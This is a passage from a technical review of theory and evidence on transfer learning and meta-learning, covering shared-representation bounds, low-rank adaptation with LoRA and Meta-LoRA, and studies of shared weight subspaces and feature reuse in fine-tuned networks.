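This condition assumes most of what one would want to prove about transfer. The learner cannot check it, because the gaps are expected losses and the target tasks are still unknown. It can also fail in simple cases, such as the earlier counterexample with every source task at (1, 0.1) and a target at (1, −0.1). The source gap is zero, but adapting by 0.1 still leaves a squared error of 0.01 on the target. If every target is at (1, −0.1), ε must be at least 0.01. Allowing adaptation by 0.2 would remove the gap but double the estimation error for the deviation from 0.071 to 0.141.

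A more concrete version of the condition comes from economics, where researchers use features from pretrained networks as control variables. In *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, Shimizu (2026) assumes that the source and target tasks share one feature map up to an approximation error. If the features come from the last hidden layer and the target model is linear in them, the target's coefficients must lie in the span of the source tasks' coefficients. In simulation, estimates of the parameter of interest centred near its true value when this condition held, but shifted clearly away from it when the target's coefficients lay outside the span.

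The error rate in this theory has one part for fitting the target model, one for the source error, which grows as the condition weakens, and one for the approximation error. Shimizu also gives a test of the condition that compares the final estimates from networks trained on the same source task with different random seeds. Disagreement among the estimates is evidence against transferability, but agreement does not establish it, since every network may miss the same direction.

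### Logistic regression

In logistic regression, labels are 0 or 1, and the log-odds of a 1 are x^T θ_t. Chua and colleagues keep the linear representation and the radius δ_0. The theorem also requires n_S to be at least n_T.

The appendix gives the full bound. The next table lists its terms for identity covariance and weights of length 1, with values for the running example at δ_0 = 0.1. The factor F is about exp(1 + δ_0) for Gaussian inputs, or 3.0 here.

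| Term | What it pays for | Data that reduce it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(k/n_T) | The target's weights | Target examples | 0.071 |
| δ_0 √(d/n_T) | The target's deviation | Target examples | 0.071 |
| F √(kd/(n_S T)) | The common representation | All source examples | 0.134 |
| F √(k/n_S) | A source task's weights | That task's examples | 0.095 |
| F δ_0 √(d/n_S) | A source task's deviation | That task's examples | 0.095 |

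The sum is 0.47. The version in the main text gives 0.19, since it leaves out F and the last two terms on the grounds that the target terms are at least as large. Applying the same technique to the target data alone gives √(d/n_T) = 0.71.

None of these figures is low enough to guarantee a useful predictor. The excess logistic loss is never more than one eighth of the mean squared error in the log-odds, so a predictor that always outputs probability one half has an excess risk of at most 0.13. The full bound would fall below 0.13 only if n_S and n_T were both about 14 times larger.

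F arises because the logistic loss is nearly flat where predictions are confident. Predicting log-odds of 1 when the true value is 0 adds 0.120 to the expected loss, but predicting 6 when the true value is 5 adds only 0.0025. A representation can therefore be quite wrong on source tasks with confident predictions and barely raise their loss, while the same error raises the loss much more on a target task with less confident predictions. With coefficient vectors of length 5, F would be about 160.

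All the terms in the table vanish with enough data per task. However, the proof obtains them by setting ε to zero, using the same step from source error to subspace error that fails in the linear case. The bound should therefore include an extra term of order δ_0²/8 for an average target, or about 0.001 here, which more data would not reduce.

### Two-layer networks

The network has 2k hidden units and computes

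f(x) = β w^T φ(B^T x),

where φ is a smooth activation function applied to each unit, and β is a fixed scale. On the relevant range, L bounds the slope of φ and μ bounds its second derivative. For the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, L is 1 and μ is 0.77. The starting point is antisymmetric, as in the linear target phase, so the network initially outputs zero.

When adaptation changes the hidden weights by Δ and the output weights by w, the output becomes

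β w^T φ(B^T x) + β Σ_i w_{0,i} φ'(b_i^T x) Δ_i^T x + remainder.

Here b_i and Δ_i are the columns of B and Δ for unit i, and w_{0,i} is its initial output weight, +1 or −1. The activation features φ(b_i^T x) are the outputs of the hidden units. The gradient features are the vectors w_{0,i} φ'(b_i^T x) x. Each is the input scaled by the slope of one unit, and it determines how a small change in that unit's weights affects the output. Both depend only on the starting point, so without the remainder, adaptation would be linear regression on fixed features.

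The remainder is small because Δ and w have lengths of order 1/β. For example, suppose a tanh unit's weighted sum starts at 0.5, adaptation adds 1/β to the sum, and the network multiplies the resulting change in output by β.

| β | Actual change | Linear approximation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.786 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.786 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.004 |

The theorem requires task t to have hidden weights B + (1/β) Σ_i a_{t,i} M_i, where the matrices M_1 to M_k are common to all tasks and a_t has length 1. Its output weights must also lie within 1/β of a common starting point. Apart from the remainder, every task is then a combination of at most 3k fixed functions. A wide enough frozen representation would fit all the tasks, so the theorem covers a rather mild form of approximate sharing.

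For these tasks, Chua and colleagues bound the average excess risk under squared loss by the order of

κL²k/√n_T + L(L + μ) k^{3/2}/√(n_S T) + L√k (L + μ)/β.

κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the features in any direction. The first term vanishes with more target data and the second with more source data. With tanh units, κ = 1 and the sizes of the running example, they are 0.22 and 0.025.

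The third term does not shrink with more data. The learner can choose a larger scale for its own network in the target phase, but β also describes how far the true tasks are from linear, which the learner cannot change. With k = 10 and tanh units, the term is 5.6/β. Reducing it to 0.01 requires β = 560, which means each task's hidden weights must lie within 0.002 of the common starting point.

### The hidden dependence on dimension

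The network bound depends on the dimension d through its assumptions, even though d does not appear in it, so it is weaker as a few-shot guarantee than it looks. The inputs have length at most 1, so the total variance of the features is at most 4kL². The theorem also requires some variance in every direction of feature space. With an antisymmetric initialisation, each unit appears twice, so this requirement can hold only after the duplicates are removed. About k(d + 1) distinct features share the total variance, so the smallest variance is at most 4L²/(d + 1).

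The largest variance is κ times the smallest. Since a target's parameters have a squared length of 2, its mean squared prediction is at most 8κL²/(d + 1), apart from the remainder. A predictor that always outputs zero has an excess risk no larger than this. The first term of the bound is smaller only if

n_T > k²(d + 1)²/64,

which is about 1.6 million in the running example, with the theorem's constant set to 1. Chua and colleagues do not discuss this comparison, but it follows from their conditions. For tasks that meet all of them, the bound becomes informative only at target samples of order k²d², far more than the linear theorem needs.

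### What gradient descent finds

As in the linear target phase, the loss is nearly convex in the adapted weights, but here it departs from convexity by an amount of order H s². Each gradient step brings the parameters closer to the best solution within C_T, unless the step is too long or the loss is already within order H s² of the minimum. Averaging over m steps gives the optimisation error in the theorem.

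For the network, H is of order β(L + μ), s is of order 1/β and G is of order βL√k, where β is now the scale the learner chooses for the target phase. The part of the bound that more steps cannot remove is of order (L + μ)/β, and the rest is about L√(k/m) after m steps. With L = 1 and k = 10, reducing this second part to 0.01 takes around 100,000 steps.

The theorem bounds the excess risk of the best iterate, the one of the m models with the lowest expected loss on new examples. A learner cannot identify that iterate from its training data. However, the proof first finds an iterate with low training loss and then shows that its expected loss is also low, so a learner can keep the iterate with the lowest training loss and have the same guarantee. The guarantee does not extend to the last iterate, which practitioners would often use.

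### Features that change substantially

Near-linearity restricts only the target phase and the differences between tasks. Source training may choose a starting representation far from where its own optimisation began, so the theorem allows the learner to discover new features during source training. But it assumes that an oracle finds these features, and does not explain how gradient descent would find them.

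Once the starting point is fixed, adaptation can reweight the features but hardly change them. Suppose a tanh unit starts out responding to the first input coordinate, x_1, but the target requires a unit that responds to x_2. In the linear approximation, changing the unit's weights adds a multiple of x_2 times the slope of tanh at x_1. That slope is 1 at x_1 = 0 and 0.42 at x_1 = 1, so the response to x_2 still depends on x_1. Without the approximation, a full change of weights would make the unit respond to x_2 alone.

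Such a change would need a larger C_T. In the theorem, this increases the estimation error in proportion to s and the optimisation term, H s², in proportion to s². The table for tanh shows the same problem at β = 1, where the error of the linear approximation is three quarters of the actual change. A network might still adapt well in that regime, but these bounds no longer give a reason to expect it. The ReLU example in which frozen training fails also uses the linear approximation, so it does not show whether a network would adapt well there either.

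### A nonlinear output on linear features

Less general models allow much better rates. Tian and colleagues extend their linear results, for subspaces within distance h of a centre, to generalised linear models such as logistic regression. They also cover regression with y = g(x^T θ_t) + noise, where g is a known increasing or decreasing function. In both cases, the bounds on the pooled tasks' coefficients are the same as for linear regression, so they still allow approximate sharing and some outlier tasks.

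For 500 source tasks with well-spread deviations and h = 0.1, the spectral bound on the squared coefficient error was 0.013. Dividing by eight gives a bound of 0.0016 on the excess logistic loss. Before any factor for transfer, the corresponding source bound from Chua and colleagues' general theorem is about 0.11. The comparison sets all constants to 1, but most of the difference comes from using the curvature of the logistic loss near the true coefficients.

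These guarantees require a larger sample. For generalised linear models, the penalised joint fit needs n_S to be at least of order k(d + log T), about 10,000 in the running example, although d + log T is enough for the spectral method. Regression with a known g needs (d + log T)^{3/2}, about 32,000, which Tian and colleagues attribute to heavy-tailed quantities in the proof. The slope of g must also be bounded away from zero, which rules out functions that flatten, such as tanh. In both models, the representation B^T x is still linear and the nonlinearity is applied after it, so these results do not cover tasks that need different nonlinear features.

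*Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) also keeps the representation linear but does not require the labels to follow a linear model. All tasks share the representation exactly. Once the learner has found it accurately enough, a new task needs a sample size well above k, but the sample size need not exceed d.

### Shared nonlinear representations

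Two results from 2026 allow a nonlinear feature map but again assume that tasks share it exactly. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, assume that one feature map serves every task well. Their learner searches for the map with which even the most demanding source task needs only a simple final predictor, rather than the map with the lowest source error. It estimates the necessary complexity from data.

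Suppose the final predictor has complexity J, roughly its number of free parameters. Fitting it to n target examples adds an error of about J log n/n, while a larger J reduces the approximation error. If a feature map makes the approximation error fall as J^{-2}, choosing J to balance the two errors gives a total error of order (n/log n)^{-2/3}. If the approximation error falls as J^{-4}, the exponent is −4/5. At 2,000 examples, these rates are 0.024 and 0.012, so the better feature map halves the error, and it helps even more with larger samples.

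Fukuchi and colleagues prove that their learner approaches the best possible exponent as the source data grow. This means that more source data make the error fall faster with each additional target example, whereas in the earlier bounds they reduce a separate term. The exponent improves slowly, however. Its shortfall is of order 1/(log n_S)^γ for some γ between 0 and 1, where n_S is the number of examples per source task, so even with γ = 1, halving the shortfall requires increasing n_S from 10,000 to 100 million. The number of source tasks must also grow, though only as a power of log n_S. The theorem also limits the complexity of the class of feature maps, and Fukuchi and colleagues call finding concrete classes that satisfy this condition "an important open problem".

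Chemlal, Germain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators*, learn these operators for multiple tasks together. A conditional mean operator takes any function of the label and returns its expected value given the input, so it yields probabilities and quantiles as well as the average label. Neural networks learn one set of functions of the input and another of the label. All tasks share both sets, but each task has its own matrix linking them. For a new task, the learner freezes both sets and computes the matrix by a closed formula. With ten functions in each set, the matrix has 100 numbers to estimate. Chemlal and colleagues prove statistical guarantees for the benefit of learning the functions jointly.

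Both methods keep the learned functions fixed on the new task, so neither can use information about the input that those functions discard.

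## Task differences of low rank

AdaptRep keeps each task near the centre by limiting the size of its change to the representation. Developers who adapt large neural networks more often limit the rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions it involves. They usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021.

### Low-rank adapters

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, here with d rows and d columns. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices,

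W + Q V^T,

where Q and V each have d rows and r columns. Training changes only Q and V. With d = 1,000 and r = 10, these contain 20,000 numbers, compared with 1,000,000 in W. The added product, called an adapter, has rank at most r. It depends on the input x only through the r weighted sums V^T x, and it changes the output only along the r columns of Q.

Small rank and small norm are different constraints. Adding 0.01 to every diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix gives a change with Frobenius norm 0.32 and rank 1,000. Adding 100 to a single entry gives a change with norm 100 and rank 1. Ignoring the first change adds little error, but reproducing it would require a full-rank adapter. The second change is too large to ignore, but a rank-one adapter can reproduce it exactly.

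For a regression task with one output, limiting only the rank rules nothing out, because a rank-1 change can produce any residual. Rank becomes informative when a task has many outputs, because its data then reveal a whole matrix.

### The model and ordinary retraining

Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, study tasks of this kind. Task t generates its d outputs by

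y = (A* + U_t U_t^T) x + noise.

All tasks share the d × d matrix A*. The matrix U_t has k columns of independent standard normal entries, so k is now the rank of a task's deviation rather than the number of features. The model requires d > k(T + 1), which makes the columns of all the U_t, including the target's, linearly independent. The source tasks have unlimited data.

These deviations are so large that the tasks would hardly count as similar if measured by norm. In the simulations of Block and colleagues, with d = 10 and k = 1, the average squared norm of a deviation is 120, compared with 100 for A*.

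Ordinary retraining fits one matrix A to all the source tasks together, by minimising

½ Σ_t ‖A* + U_t U_t^T − A‖_F².

Setting the gradient to zero gives

A = A* + (1/T) Σ_t U_t U_t^T.

The learner recovers A* plus the average of the deviations, which has rank kT because the columns of the U_t are independent. The target's own deviation adds another k, so an adapter needs rank k(T + 1) to reach the target exactly. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and T = 50 source tasks, the required rank is 510. In the first version of their paper, Block and colleagues wrote that the best possible test error grows with T, and that "using more retraining tasks provably hurts downstream performance".

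### Do more tasks hurt?

The claim about the test error does not follow from the rank. Write D_t for U_t U_t^T, and suppose that the column spaces of all the D_t are perpendicular and that each D_t has k nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to a. The squared norm of D_t is then ka². The cross terms tr(D_s D_t) vanish when s and t differ, so the squared norm of the average is

(1/T²) Σ_t ‖D_t‖_F² = ka²/T.

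Going from one task to 50 therefore raises the rank of the error from k to 50k but reduces its squared norm to 2 per cent of what it was.

With unlimited target data and an adapter of fixed rank k, more source tasks reduce the target's error. The difference between the target's matrix and the retrained one has k singular values of size a, from the target's own deviation, and kT of size a/T, from the average over the T source tasks. The best rank-k adapter removes the first group and leaves a squared error of ka²/T.

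Stable rank reflects this better than rank does. It divides the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix by the square of its largest singular value, so weak directions add little to it. For the difference just described, the stable rank is k(1 + 1/T). With k = 10 and T = 50, the stable rank is 10.2 and the rank is 510.

In Block and colleagues' own model the deviations are random, and they do not average to zero because U_t U_t^T has no negative eigenvalues. Their mean is k times the identity matrix I. The expected squared norm of the average deviation is

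k²d + kd(d + 1)/T.

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, this is 10.1 million for one task, 1.1 million for 10 tasks and 0.3 million for 50. It approaches 0.1 million as the number of tasks T grows.

With very many tasks, ordinary retraining thus finds the mean of the tasks, A* + kI. In norm, this mean is slightly closer to the tasks than A* is, with an average squared distance of 10.01 million compared with 10.11 million. In rank, A* is much closer, because a task differs from A* by a matrix of rank 10 and from A* + kI by a matrix of rank 1,000.

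Block and colleagues revised the claim in 2025 in *Meta-Learning Provably Learns Adaptable Foundation Models*. The paper shows that when the number of source tasks T is large, fine-tuning with an adapter of rank r leaves an error of order (d − r)k², which does not grow with T. In another theorem, the total loss on the source tasks is of order Tkd², which grows with T only because it is a sum over T tasks.

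### The finite-sample results

The revision, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Provable Meta-Learning with Low-Rank Adaptations* (2025), makes a different case against using more tasks. It applies a bound by Bunea, She and Wegkamp on fitting a matrix of known rank. If the target differs from the starting matrix by rank r, the best adapter of rank r has a squared prediction error of at most the order of

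σ²rd/n_T,

summed over the d outputs and measured on the target's training inputs. Ordinary retraining requires r = k(T + 1), so its bound is of order kTd/n_T. Starting from A* requires only r = k, which gives kd/n_T. The next table divides these by d to give the error per output, with d = 1,000, k = 10, n_T = 2,000, σ = 1 and constants set to 1.

| Starting matrix | Adapter rank needed | Bound per output |
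|---|---|---|
| A* | 10 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary retraining, T = 2 | 30 | 0.015 |
| Ordinary retraining, T = 50 | 510 | 0.255 |
| Any matrix, with no limit on rank | 1,000 | 0.5 |

The first and last values are the familiar k/n_T and d/n_T of the running example.

However, the learner does not have to use an adapter large enough to remove the whole average deviation. In the perpendicular example, ignoring one direction of the average adds a²/T² to the squared error, while learning it adds about σ²d/n_T. Ignoring these directions is better once T exceeds about

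(a/σ) √(n_T/d).

Up to constants, the extra error from ordinary retraining is the smaller of σ²kTd/n_T and ka²/T. It rises with T until the two terms are equal, then falls. For a = 10, they are equal at about 14 tasks, and with 50 tasks the extra error per output is 0.02 rather than 0.25.

Block and colleagues' deviations are much larger, and a is close to d. When a = 1,000, the threshold is about 1,400 tasks, but the condition d > k(T + 1) allows fewer than 100. So adding tasks hurts ordinary retraining when deviations are this large and the learner uses an adapter big enough to remove them, but it can help when deviations are moderate.

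### What the meta-objective recovers

Block and colleagues' alternative, Meta-LoRA, gives each source task its own adapter during retraining. It chooses a common matrix A and, for each task, a matrix F_t = V_t V_t^T of rank at most k, to minimise

½ Σ_t ‖(A* + D_t) − (A + F_t)‖_F².

This resembles AdaptRep's source phase, with a limit on rank in place of the radius. The true A* and D_t give a loss of zero, so every global minimum must also have zero loss. At such a minimum, A + F_t = A* + D_t for every task. The error in the common matrix, C = A − A*, therefore satisfies

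C = D_t − F_t for every t.

Both D_t and F_t have rank at most k, so C has rank at most 2k, regardless of the number of tasks. An adapter of rank 3k is therefore enough for the target.

With one or two source tasks, this guarantee is no better than the one for ordinary retraining, whose error has rank k for one task and 2k for two. It is better from three tasks onward, when C must be zero and the learner recovers A* exactly.

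The case k = 1, where each D_t is u_t u_t^T for a single vector u_t, shows why three tasks are enough. If C had rank 2, its column space would be a plane containing every u_t, but three independent vectors cannot lie in one plane. If C had rank 1, every u_t would point in the same direction, which independence also rules out. So C is zero.

Two vectors do fit in a plane, so two tasks can leave A* undetermined. Suppose the deviations are e1 e1^T and e2 e2^T. The correct A* fits both tasks, but so does a matrix that differs from it, in the first two rows and columns, by

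C = [ −0.5625, −0.9375 ; −0.9375, −0.5625 ].

The adapters that go with it use the vectors (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25).

Block and colleagues prove that three tasks are enough for recovery for every k. They call this surprising because earlier results on shared representations required at least k tasks. Those results mostly concern tasks with one output, each of which provides a single coefficient vector, whereas here the learner knows a full d × d matrix for each task without error.

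Finding a global minimum is a separate problem. For T = 2, Block and colleagues prove that every second-order stationary point, where the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, is a global minimum. Standard methods such as perturbed gradient descent can find such a point. For three or more tasks, some deviations produce poor local minima, so the optimisation theorem covers only T = 2, the case in which A* may not be unique. In their simulations with random deviations, however, plain gradient descent almost never got stuck in a poor local minimum.

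The recovery theorem also assumes that the deviations have rank exactly k and that the source data is unlimited. If the deviations are only approximately of rank k, the loss generally cannot reach zero, and the theorem does not bound the error in A.

### Simulations

The linear simulations in the revision use d = 10, k = 1, three source tasks with 5,000 examples each, 100 target examples and noise with standard deviation 0.1. Block and colleagues changed one of these values at a time and averaged the results over ten trials. Meta-LoRA had a lower target error than ordinary retraining in every setting.

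They also report that ordinary retraining did worse as the number of source tasks T rose from two to three and five, and take this as support for the theory. But they also changed the rank of the target adapter, using rank 3 for T = 2 and rank 1 for T = 3 and 5. Rank 3 equals k(T + 1) for T = 2, so that adapter could remove the whole error of ordinary retraining, which a rank-1 adapter cannot do for T = 3 or 5.

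With rank 1 and unlimited data, the remaining squared error in this model is roughly 9 + 99/T, or 42 for three tasks and 29 for five. The reported deterioration therefore more likely comes from the smaller adapter than from the extra tasks.

A second set of simulations used a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and rank-k adapters throughout. Meta-LoRA performed better with more source tasks. Meta-LoRA with 100 target examples outperformed ordinary retraining with as many as 10,000.

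### RoBERTa-Large on ConvAI2

Block and colleagues also tested the method on RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters. The dataset, ConvAI2, contains conversations between people who play assigned personas, and each persona is a task. The model has to pick the true next line of a conversation from 20 candidates, so guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time.

They retrained the model on ten personas with an average of 117 training examples each, then fine-tuned it separately on ten new ones. For each new task they took the best held-out accuracy over all training epochs, and reported the median of five trials.

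| Retraining | Adapter rank on the target | Average accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 41.5 |
| Meta-LoRA, rank 8 | 8 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary | 16 | 39.6 |
| Meta-LoRA, rank 8 | 16 | 47.5 |
| Meta-LoRA, rank 16 | 16 | 40.2 |

Meta-LoRA with rank 8 did better than ordinary retraining in all ten columns of the results, at both target ranks. With rank 16 in both phases, Meta-LoRA's average advantage was only 0.7 points.

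The effect of rank does not match the theory well. If ordinary retraining left a high-rank error, a larger target adapter should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell by two points. Meta-LoRA with rank 8 gained from a larger target adapter, although by the theorem, the original rank is enough with ten source tasks. Block and colleagues suggest that a low rank during retraining acts as regularisation. With so few examples, this regularisation may matter more than the rank of the error.

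The size of the gain is also open to doubt. All 50 accuracies behind these averages match fractions with denominators of 16, 30, 46, 62, 78, 94, 110, 125, 141 and 157, in task order. The held-out sets of ten personas would be unlikely to grow so evenly, which suggests that each figure is the accuracy over all tasks so far rather than on one task.

If so, the last column gives the accuracy over all ten tasks. At rank 8, Meta-LoRA would answer 67 of 157 questions correctly and ordinary retraining 64, a gap of 1.9 points instead of 4.2. At rank 16, the counts would be 70 for Meta-LoRA retrained with rank 8, 63 for Meta-LoRA retrained with rank 16 and 61 for ordinary retraining. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Choosing the best epoch on the same held-out data also makes every accuracy somewhat too high.

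### Rank and norm in trained adapters

Trained adapters tend to be simpler than their rank allows. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* reports that when the adapter rank was varied from 1 to the full dimension of the layer, the stable rank of the trained change grew much more slowly than the permitted rank. A learner may therefore choose a large r and still get a change dominated by a few directions.

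LoRA training also tends to keep the norm small. Kim et al. (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, proved that, in what they consider the realistic setting, training reaches either a global minimum of low rank and small magnitude or a different kind of solution with high rank and large magnitude. They argue that two common choices favour the first outcome: starting the adapter at zero and using weight decay, which penalises large weights. In practice, LoRA therefore often learns a change that is small in both rank and magnitude, whereas Block and colleagues' theory limits only the rank.

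### Adapters shared among similar tasks

Block and colleagues assume that the deviations of different tasks point in independent directions. Magakyan and colleagues instead assume that similar tasks need changes in similar directions. Their method, CoLoRA, starts from a fixed pretrained matrix W and gives task t the matrix

W + Q Λ_t V^T.

All tasks share Q and V, and only the r × r matrix Λ_t is specific to each task. With d = 1,000, r = 10 and 500 tasks, separate adapters would have 10 million parameters in total. CoLoRA has 20,000 in Q and V plus 100 for each task, or 70,000 in total.

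If the deviations have the form Q Λ_t V^T, the problem with ordinary retraining largely disappears, because the growth in rank depends on the tasks having unrelated deviations. The average of any number of these matrices still has rank at most r, so an adapter of rank r can correct it for a new task that shares the same Q and V.

The subspace scores of separately trained adapters suggest that some language tasks share directions. Magakyan and colleagues found relatively high scores for the two list-counting tasks mentioned earlier, for two tasks that apply arithmetic rules to lists, and for two that count letters in a sentence. The list-counting tasks also resembled the letter-counting tasks. The comparison leaves out the row spaces because LoRA's second factor tends to stay close to its random starting value, so adapters with the same starting value would look alike even for unrelated tasks.

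Magakyan and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts the benefit of joint training. They took one task with little data, which was to remove the even numbers from a list, and trained it jointly with different sets of three other tasks. The more similar the other tasks were, the more joint training improved on training alone. This result is more useful evidence than the scores themselves, though it concerns a single simple task.

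Their theory covers linear regression with noiseless labels, where each task's matrix is approximately Q Λ_t V^T. They define the similarity of a collection as the lowest score between any two tasks, for either column or row spaces, so it depends on the least similar tasks, as h does. They prove that alternating minimisation, which updates some of the matrices while holding the others fixed, recovers the true matrices.

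Sharing every direction becomes harder to justify as the number of tasks grows. *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation* (2026) proposes mtLoRA, which preserves adapter directions with large singular values as shared knowledge and pushes the weaker ones towards being perpendicular so that tasks interfere less. On four image and language benchmarks with 15 to 25 tasks each, it improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 2.3 per cent, with 47 per cent fewer parameters.

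## Evidence from real models and datasets

The theory assumes that each task has a good representation close to a common one, and it predicts that a learner does better by adjusting the common representation when it fits a task imperfectly. Researchers have tested the assumption by comparing the weights of trained networks, and the prediction by comparing frozen features with fine-tuned ones. Very few studies have tested both on the same tasks.

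### Shared subspaces in trained weights

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 networks, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 Vision Transformers (image classifiers), 177 versions of GPT-2 and 50 of LLaMA3-8B. For each layer, they stacked the weights of all models with the same architecture, subtracted an average and applied principal component analysis. Each Mistral adapter has rank 16, so the 500 adapters together supply 8,000 vectors for each of the adapter's two factors. Kaushik and colleagues report that 16 or fewer directions hold most of the information in every layer.

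This method looks for a single subspace that can hold all the tasks and measures how much lies outside it on average, whereas h depends on the worst task. It does not compute the angles between tasks, and Kaushik and colleagues describe the individual tasks as having distinct subspaces within the joint one. Their result therefore supports a frozen representation with enough features more than it supports small deviations from a common centre.

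They also projected models onto the shared subspace and tested whether the projected models still worked. The models tested in each row below were not used to find the subspace. Rouge-L measures the overlap between a model's text and a reference answer.

| Models tested | Measure | Original | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral adapters for nine tasks | Rouge-L | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| Five Vision Transformers | Accuracy, per cent | 91.3 | 87.8 |
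| Five ResNet-50 image classifiers, keeping 80 per cent of the variance | Accuracy, per cent | 81.0 | 77.9 |
| The same classifiers, keeping 60 per cent | Accuracy, per cent | 81.0 | 56.7 |

Projecting the Mistral adapters onto the leftover directions instead of the leading ones gave far worse results, so the leading directions matter. The part outside the subspace also matters, since the Vision Transformers' error rate rises from 8.7 to 12.2 per cent without it.

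Kaushik and colleagues prove that the estimated subspace becomes more accurate as the number of tasks grows. They say the theorem does not imply that a small shared subspace exists, and treat that as an empirical question. They also note that different pairs of factors can give the same LoRA adapter, so the directions they find describe the stored factors rather than the adapter's effect.

Some of the overlap may come from shared initialisation. If the 500 adapters started from the same random values, the LoRA factor that stays close to its initial values would show 16 shared directions even for unrelated tasks. The other factor starts at zero, so shared initialisation would not explain why the projected adapters still work.

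A shared checkpoint could have a similar effect on the full models. Many of the Vision Transformers have the same public checkpoint in their names, and many of the GPT-2 models are versions of one program, GPT2SP, for different software projects. Subtracting the average model would remove a common checkpoint, but the method subtracts one average per feature, which leaves most of the checkpoint in the data. Kaushik and colleagues list this as one of the ways their procedure departs from their theory.

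The ResNet-50 models in the table avoid this problem because each started from its own random values. However, the analysis treats every convolution kernel as a separate vector. A 3 × 3 kernel has only nine entries, so a low-dimensional subspace is much less surprising there than in a layer with thousands of inputs.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training generative models on network weights, cites the shared-subspace result but calls it "still preliminary".

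### Networks with different starting values

A task does not always determine the subspace that a network learns. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compares small networks trained on modular arithmetic from different random initial weights. The 60 strongest weight directions of two such networks overlapped no more than random subspaces would, with a mean cosine of the principal angles of 0.466, compared with 0.487 for random subspaces. However, the networks had learned the same solution in different coordinates, and a rotation could align them.

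Low overlap between two networks' weights does not rule out a shared representation, because the networks may express it in rotated bases. High overlap, in turn, may come from a shared initialisation. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) reports that the leading subspaces of networks with different initialisations aligned in one training regime, while in another their overlap stayed at the level of chance. Kaushik and colleagues' claim that networks converge on shared subspaces regardless of initialisation therefore does not hold for every kind of network.

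### Reusing features or changing them

The debate about whether features need to change for a new task began with MAML. In 2019, Raghu and colleagues asked whether MAML works because its features change quickly on a new task or because its starting features already suit that task. They compared each layer before and after adaptation and found that only the final layer changed much. ANIL, which adapts only the final layer, did about as well as MAML on standard few-shot benchmarks.

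Those benchmarks take source and target tasks from the same dataset, so the distance between the tasks' representations is probably small. If so, the theory also predicts little benefit from adapting the features. In 2020, Oh and colleagues tried the reverse with BOIL, which adapts the features and keeps the final layer fixed. BOIL improved on MAML, most clearly when the target tasks came from a different dataset. This fits the theory, although the only evidence that the representations were further apart is that the datasets differed.

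In a more recent comparison, Kaushik and colleagues fixed the shared directions and trained only the coefficients for a new task, about 10,000 parameters for a Vision Transformer that has 86 million. On five image datasets, accuracy was between 1.6 and 8.7 percentage points lower than with full training. On six language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the same approach averaged 84.0, slightly above the 83.7 of separately trained LoRA adapters. The comparison does not include the distance of each new task from the subspace these directions span, so we cannot tell whether distance explains why a fixed subspace was enough for the language tasks but not for the images.

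### How far fine-tuning moves a network

*CERSA* (2026) compares the leading subspaces of a large Vision Transformer before and after fine-tuning. Their similarity exceeded 99.5 per cent on every downstream task, which looks like pure feature reuse.

*Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) found that full fine-tuning changed the strongest directions of the weight matrices more in models of satellite images than in models of ordinary photographs. It compared the subspaces spanned by the 32 strongest directions of each matrix before and after fine-tuning, using the mean squared cosine of the principal angles between them, which is 1 if the subspaces coincide. This measure was close to 1 for the photograph models on standard photograph benchmarks, but averaged only about 0.54 for the satellite models.

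This overlap depends on the quality of the pretrained model. On PASTIS, a crop-mapping task, it was 0.40 with the general image model DINOv2 and 0.91 with its successor, DINOv3. The overlap also depends on the target task. In the attention layers of the weather model Aurora, it was 0.99 after fine-tuning at the pretraining resolution and 0.90 after fine-tuning on a finer grid.

A mean squared cosine of 0.54 corresponds to a root-mean-square sine of 0.68, and the largest sine, which h uses, must be at least that large. With h = 0.68, the spectral bound for a typical target in the running example would be about 0.47, barely below the single-task rate of 0.5. Read literally, this leaves almost no room for transfer, yet pretraining clearly helped on all five satellite benchmarks in the main comparison.

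One reason may be that the largest angle is a strict measure for real networks. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares the weight changes that different training methods produce in a language model. For supervised fine-tuning and a close variant called RFT, the median smallest angle between their ten leading directions was 6.7 degrees, but the median largest was 36 degrees. The strongest directions nearly coincide, but the largest angle would still give an h of 0.59.

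### Whether larger movements bring larger gains

Turkoglu and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with two restricted methods, LoRA and singular-value fine-tuning. Singular-value fine-tuning keeps every pretrained direction and adjusts only its strength, so it is close to using frozen features. If distance determines how much changing the representation helps, full fine-tuning should outperform singular-value fine-tuning by a larger margin where the overlap is low.

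The scores below are percentages, averaged over five pretrained models for MADOS, PASTIS and FLAIR-2, and over four for BraDD and TimeMatch. They are accuracies for TimeMatch and a standard measure of segmentation quality for the other datasets. The overlap is for attention layers.

| Dataset | Overlap after full fine-tuning | Full | LoRA | Singular values only | Full minus singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
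| MADOS | 0.77 | 59.5 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 1.8 |
| PASTIS | 0.54 | 37.6 | 36.4 | 34.8 | 2.8 |
| BraDD | 0.53 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 54.8 | −1.4 |
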